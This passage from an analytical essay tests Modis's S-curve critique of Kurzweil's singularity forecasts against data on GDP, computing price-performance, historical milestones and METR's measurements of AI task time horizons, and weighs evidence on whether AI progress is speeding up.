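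The GDP forecast has been more accurate than the internet forecast, but still not very accurate. Modis thought that American output had almost reached the midpoint of its S-curve and that its growth would progressively slow from 2013. A logistic curve that matches the output of 1929 and has its midpoint in 2013 rises by about 22 percent between 2013 and 2024. Real output rose by about 31 percent over that period, according to figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

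Economic growth averaged nearly 2.5 percent a year from 2012 to 2024, up from 1.8 percent between 2000 and 2012, a period that included a deep recession. That is still well below the roughly 3.5 percent of the second half of the twentieth century. Modis was therefore right that the economy had departed from its old exponential, but the further slowdown has not happened.

### Price-performance since 2005

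The fairest test of Kurzweil's claim is his own measure, the amount of computing power a dollar buys after inflation. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he reports that this amount has grown about 11,200-fold since his earlier book appeared in 2005. That is more than a hundred times the growth Modis's rule would have allowed if computing had been at its knee that year.

The same number counts against Kurzweil's claim that growth is accelerating. A factor of 11,200 over eighteen years is about 13.5 doublings, or one every sixteen months. In 2005 he put the doubling time at about a year and expected it to keep shrinking. Even a constant doubling time of one year would have produced a factor of about 260,000. In his 2012 commentary, he says price-performance had improved several billion times since he was an undergraduate in the late 1960s. That also works out to a doubling every sixteen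 or seventeen months, which fits a plain exponential rather than a double one.

Even sixteen months may be too short a doubling time, because the latest machine on Kurzweil's chart is a specialised AI chip, Google's TPU v5e. Such chips gain much of their speed by working with short, imprecise numbers, which suit AI but not every calculation. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. At that pace, it would grow about 150-fold in eighteen years, which is still slightly above Modis's limit.

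Kurzweil could object that a study of graphics processors alone leaves out the gain from switching to them. That switch is good evidence for his view of paradigms. Around 2005 the clock speed of ordinary processors stopped rising quickly, because faster chips ran too hot. Manufacturers turned to chips that perform many calculations at once, and the price of computing kept falling. But Kurzweil's book had predicted that the sixth paradigm would be three-dimensional molecular computing. Memory makers now stack cells in more than 200 layers, but processors still have most of their transistors in a single layer of silicon. If almost any new method counts as a paradigm, Kurzweil will always be able to name one afterwards.

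The slower pace would delay Kurzweil's date, which requires about thirty doublings after the early 2030s. Those would take forty years at sixteen months each, or seventy-five at two and a half years each. Even if everything went to plan until the early 2030s, the sixteen-month pace would move his hardware threshold into the 2070s.

Kurzweil nonetheless kept 2045 as the date of the Singularity in his 2024 book, along with his older forecast of human-level AI by 2029. In *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, Sarosiek (2025) criticises the book as overly idealistic, mainly because it neglects ethical and social dilemmas. The arithmetic behind the 2045 date is at least as serious a problem.

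### The level that matters

A second commentary on Modis's essay, by Vernor Vinge, avoids the dispute over dates. Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, defines it as the rise of superhuman intelligence through technology, without reference to infinite or even exponential growth. He writes that the important questions are how much computation and software this requires and whether progress will reach that level. He considers himself an extreme techno-optimist and expects it will, barring a catastrophe such as nuclear war.

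On this definition, the logistic growth Modis argues for would prevent the Singularity only if its ceiling were below the level needed. His limit for supercomputers, 10^25 operations per second, is a billion times Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain. If that estimate is even roughly right, the obstacle would have to be software rather than hardware, and Modis offers no curve for software.

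## Modis's milestone forecasts and the course of AI progress

Modis offers a curve for change in general, though not for software, and uses it to forecast the next great turning point in history. The curve is based on major milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet, that he collected for two articles published in 2002 and 2003. Kurzweil's first chapter plots the gaps between the same milestones on logarithmic scales and shows them shrinking steadily.

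### The milestone lists

Modis acknowledges that the lists are weak. He had looked for independent lists, but two of the fourteen were heavily influenced by the other twelve. One came without dates from the biochemist Paul Boyer, a Nobel laureate, and Modis supplied them. The other consisted of Modis's own guesses. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class. Only the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar gave dates for the whole span since the Big Bang. The other compilers mostly covered the periods they specialised in, so the periods were weighted unevenly.

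Modis complains that Kurzweil neither checked these data nor estimated their uncertainty. Instead, Kurzweil added a fifteenth set, the average of thirteen of the others, and claimed to have fifteen independent sources.

Modis pooled the lists, 302 milestones in all, into a histogram and took its peaks as 28 "canonical" milestones. The last of them, dated 1995, combines the Internet with the sequencing of the human genome. The histogram's time bins are logarithmic, with widths ranging from billions of years to decades. Peaks in such a histogram tend to lie further apart the older they are, so some of the crowding towards the present probably comes from the method. Someone counting back from 1900 might well have found milestones crowding towards 1900.

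Modis raised a related doubt himself in 2012. People remember recent events better than distant ones, and he conceded that this alone could explain the exponential pattern. He gave the example of a woman who told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet.

### How equal importance leads to infinite change

To turn dates into a measure of change, Modis defines a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumes that all canonical milestones are equally important. With that importance set at 1, the change that milestone i brings is

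ΔC_i = 1 / (t_(i+1) - t_i)

The formula therefore assigns a change of 0.02 to a milestone that precedes the next by 50 years, and 0.04 to one that precedes it by 25. Because the formula uses only dates, it measures how closely the milestones are spaced and provides no separate evidence of how much the world changed.

Kurzweil objected that shorter gaps between milestones do not always mean greater complexity, since a mass extinction reduces it. Modis replied that extinctions make room for new species, so complexity is higher than before by the next milestone.

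Modis fits two curves to the change per milestone, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve of a logistic's growth rate. The bell-shaped curve fits slightly better, but he wrote in 2006 that the uncertainties were too great to take the fits seriously.

On the exponential, each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the one before, so each gap is 2.1 times shorter. Starting from 1995, the gaps in years are roughly

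13.7 + 6.5 + 3.1 + 1.5 + 0.7 + ...

This series has infinitely many terms but adds up to only about 26 years. Infinitely many milestones, and with them infinite change, would therefore arrive by about 2021. Modis puts the date within a year of 2022. The change per milestone is proportional to 1/(T - t), where t is the calendar date and T is the final date, so it becomes infinite when t reaches T.

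Kurzweil's exponentials behave differently because they describe growth over years rather than milestones. A quantity that doubles every year is enormous after a century but still finite. An uneventful 2022 therefore refutes exponential growth per milestone but not Kurzweil's law about computing. Modis also acknowledged that his date could easily be wrong by more than twenty years, which would be enough to include 2045.

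### The forecasts and their revisions

The two curves give very different dates for the milestones after the Internet:

| Future milestone | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2020) dated the exponential's first three milestones to 2008, 2015 and 2018 and pointed out that none had appeared. He took this as confirmation that there was no need for a Singularity. He suggested that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

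But *The Singularity Myth* contains another estimate that failed in much the same way. Modis starts from Kurzweil's claim that the world is now at the knee of the curve, where growth starts to look explosive, and adds his own rule that the remaining growth beyond the knee is less than a factor of 100. He therefore placed the midpoint of the S-curve at the fourth future milestone. The first would come 13.4 years after 1995, in 2008. By the fourth, in 2020, milestones would be arriving every half-year, and after that they would become less frequent.

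The absence of a milestone in 2008 counts against Modis's own knee argument as well as against the exponential. He could blame Kurzweil for the position of the knee, but in 2006 he described the knee-based estimate of 13.4 years and the logistic estimate of 38 years as being "in good agreement", and gave them as the range for the next milestone.

The logistic forecast was wrong in the other direction. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) names AI as the latest milestone, dates it to 2023 and compares its importance to that of the Internet. That date is ten years earlier than the logistic forecast, though within the wide range he gave in 2006. He now expects the next milestone between 2050 and 2052, perhaps a group of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

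Modis regards the new results as largely compatible with the old. He still finds that the change per milestone is at its peak and about to decline, but the peak has moved from the mid-1990s, where he put it in 2012, to close to the arrival of AI. The last four gaps in his 2025 data are about 127, 55, 44 and 28 years, each shorter than the one before. The last two shrank by less than the factor of 2.1 that the exponential requires, which supports his case against it. But the decline he forecasts does not yet appear in the data.

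The fit to the new data has an R-squared of 0.985. Modis criticized the use of this statistic in Kurzweil's charts, but here he also checks for systematic bias, which partly meets his own objection. Still, he fits three parameters to 13 points, and the most recent few points largely determine the result.

The choice of points is also subjective. Modis wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates, but only two are among the four scientists who suggested additions to his list. His main sources are lists by Sagan and Boyer, one he compiled with a colleague, and one that ChatGPT produced and he edited. The dates depend on judgement too, because Modis dates each milestone from when society began to feel its impact. Had he dated AI from the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition instead, the last gap would be 17 years.

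Modis answers the doubt about memory by pointing out that his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, which are too recent for anyone to have forgotten a major event from that period. This addresses forgetting, but people can also overrate recent events. His entry for 2023 groups AI with big data and social media, although in 2012 he wondered whether anyone would remember Facebook in a thousand years.

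Modis became more cautious in May 2026. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he calls the milestones a "heuristic indicator" and says that complexity may be at a historical peak. He still expects a cluster around 2050, but he leaves open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

In the same paper, Modis suggests slowing population growth as a cause of the slowdown. On his curve, world population growth peaked in 1997, about 25 years before complexity did, which is roughly the time a newborn needs to grow up and start contributing new ideas. He grants that this is not proof. The link would weaken if AI systems took over much of the research people now do.

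### An S-curve for AI

Researchers now have the same dispute about AI. The nonprofit METR times professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs AI models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long professionals take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR (2026) found that the longest horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani proposed an S-curve instead. They fitted a logistic curve, or sigmoid, to the 15 frontier models from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, which would mean growth was already slowing.

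The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They fitted their curve to the horizons, whereas METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. An error by a factor of two counts equally for a one-minute horizon and a two-hour one on a logarithmic scale, but on an ordinary scale the fit depends almost entirely on the latest few models.

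Ge and colleagues attribute the growth to two technologies in turn. Gains from larger models and more training data began to level off, and then companies learned to train models to reason step by step, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. In their second model of this growth, they multiply base ability by a reasoning factor, and each follows its own S-curve. The midpoints are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

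Ge and colleagues also prove a general result about products of evenly spaced S-curves. Each component adds to the percentage growth rate until it nears its midpoint, and adds little after that. Total growth therefore looks exponential at first, slows as the components mature, and stops once the last one has matured. This resembles Kurzweil's succession of paradigms, except that new paradigms eventually stop arriving. They leave open whether another breakthrough will come, and call continued exponential growth plausible.

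Their two-part model stays close to METR's projection until about July 2026 and then flattens, but measured horizons have kept rising since then. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours.

The simple sigmoid rules that out. It had already passed its midpoint when GPT-5 appeared in August 2025 with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so its ceiling must be below about five hours. The two-part model suggests a higher ceiling of roughly ten hours. If horizons had doubled every seven months from one hour in March 2025, they would have reached about five hours in July 2026. By then the reasoning factor had passed its midpoint and could at most double again.

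The 27-hour figure is not strictly comparable with the older data because it comes partly from new, harder tasks, which METR added because the old ones were too short. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours on the old tasks are unreliable. METR posted that warning in May 2026, on the day it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so horizons had probably reached that range even on the old tasks.

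METR rejects a logistic fit because it sees no slowing in the data and because small changes in early data produce very different ceilings. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues had found the same problem in their simulated epidemic, where the estimated midpoint stayed close to the date of the forecast. The midpoint of June 2025, five months before the last data point, fits that pattern. The peak in Modis's milestones also fits it, because the peak has moved forward with his data.

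### What the measurements can show

A time horizon is harder to interpret than calculations per second. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs to complete it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models, and let difficulty vary freely with that time instead.

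Nguyen and Fithian found that for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, human time barely predicts difficulty for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth, and their measure of ability, when rescaled, almost coincides with METR's estimates. But they warn that the relationship between length and difficulty may have more flat or steep stretches among longer tasks. The faster doubling of 2026 could therefore partly reflect tasks whose difficulty for AI rises slowly with their length.

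The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate is thus more reliable than the 27-hour figure, though the reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks.

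Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that no existing scale can show whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling. Either claim needs a unit that represents the same amount of improvement at every point on the scale, as a degree Celsius does for temperature, but benchmarks only rank models. The objection applies equally to the claim that scores follow an S-curve.

Percentage scores show the difficulty most clearly, because they must level off even if ability does not. Suppose a model's odds of solving a problem double every six months. A score of 1 percent rises to 50 percent after about 40 months and 99 percent after about 80, then hardly changes. The score follows an exact logistic curve even though the odds grow exponentially throughout.

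METR's method has the same property. It models the chance p of completing a task that takes a person time L as

p = 1 / (1 + (L/h)^b)

where h is the model's horizon and b is a positive constant. If h grows exponentially, (L/h)^b shrinks exponentially, and p follows a logistic curve in time for every task of fixed length. A flat line near 100 percent therefore means that the test has become too easy. The horizon avoids this limit in principle, since it has no maximum, but in practice METR can measure it only as far as its longest tasks allow.

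### Whether AI progress is speeding up

The evidence from AI is relevant to Modis's claim that change will soon slow, but not to his claim that all growth eventually reaches a ceiling. A few years of rapid growth cannot rule out a ceiling, since an S-curve also begins with rapid growth. The evidence tests the slowdown claim only indirectly, because Modis forecasts how often world-changing events occur, while METR measures how well models perform tasks.

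An early slowdown in AI looks unlikely. The doubling time has shortened, and METR has also studied progress inside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

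Outsiders cannot fully check this result. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The gains are also uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November tasks included some that require judgement, and that when AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. Developers can train a model intensively where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but this is much harder where success is vaguely defined or takes years to confirm. If research depends mostly on this kind of judgement, longer horizons on coding tasks will speed it up less than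 the curve suggests.

Data from real work point the same way. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A much shorter horizon can still grow just as fast, so these ratios alone are not evidence of slowing. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. This is more relevant to Modis's argument, but four months at one company are too short a record to establish a trend.
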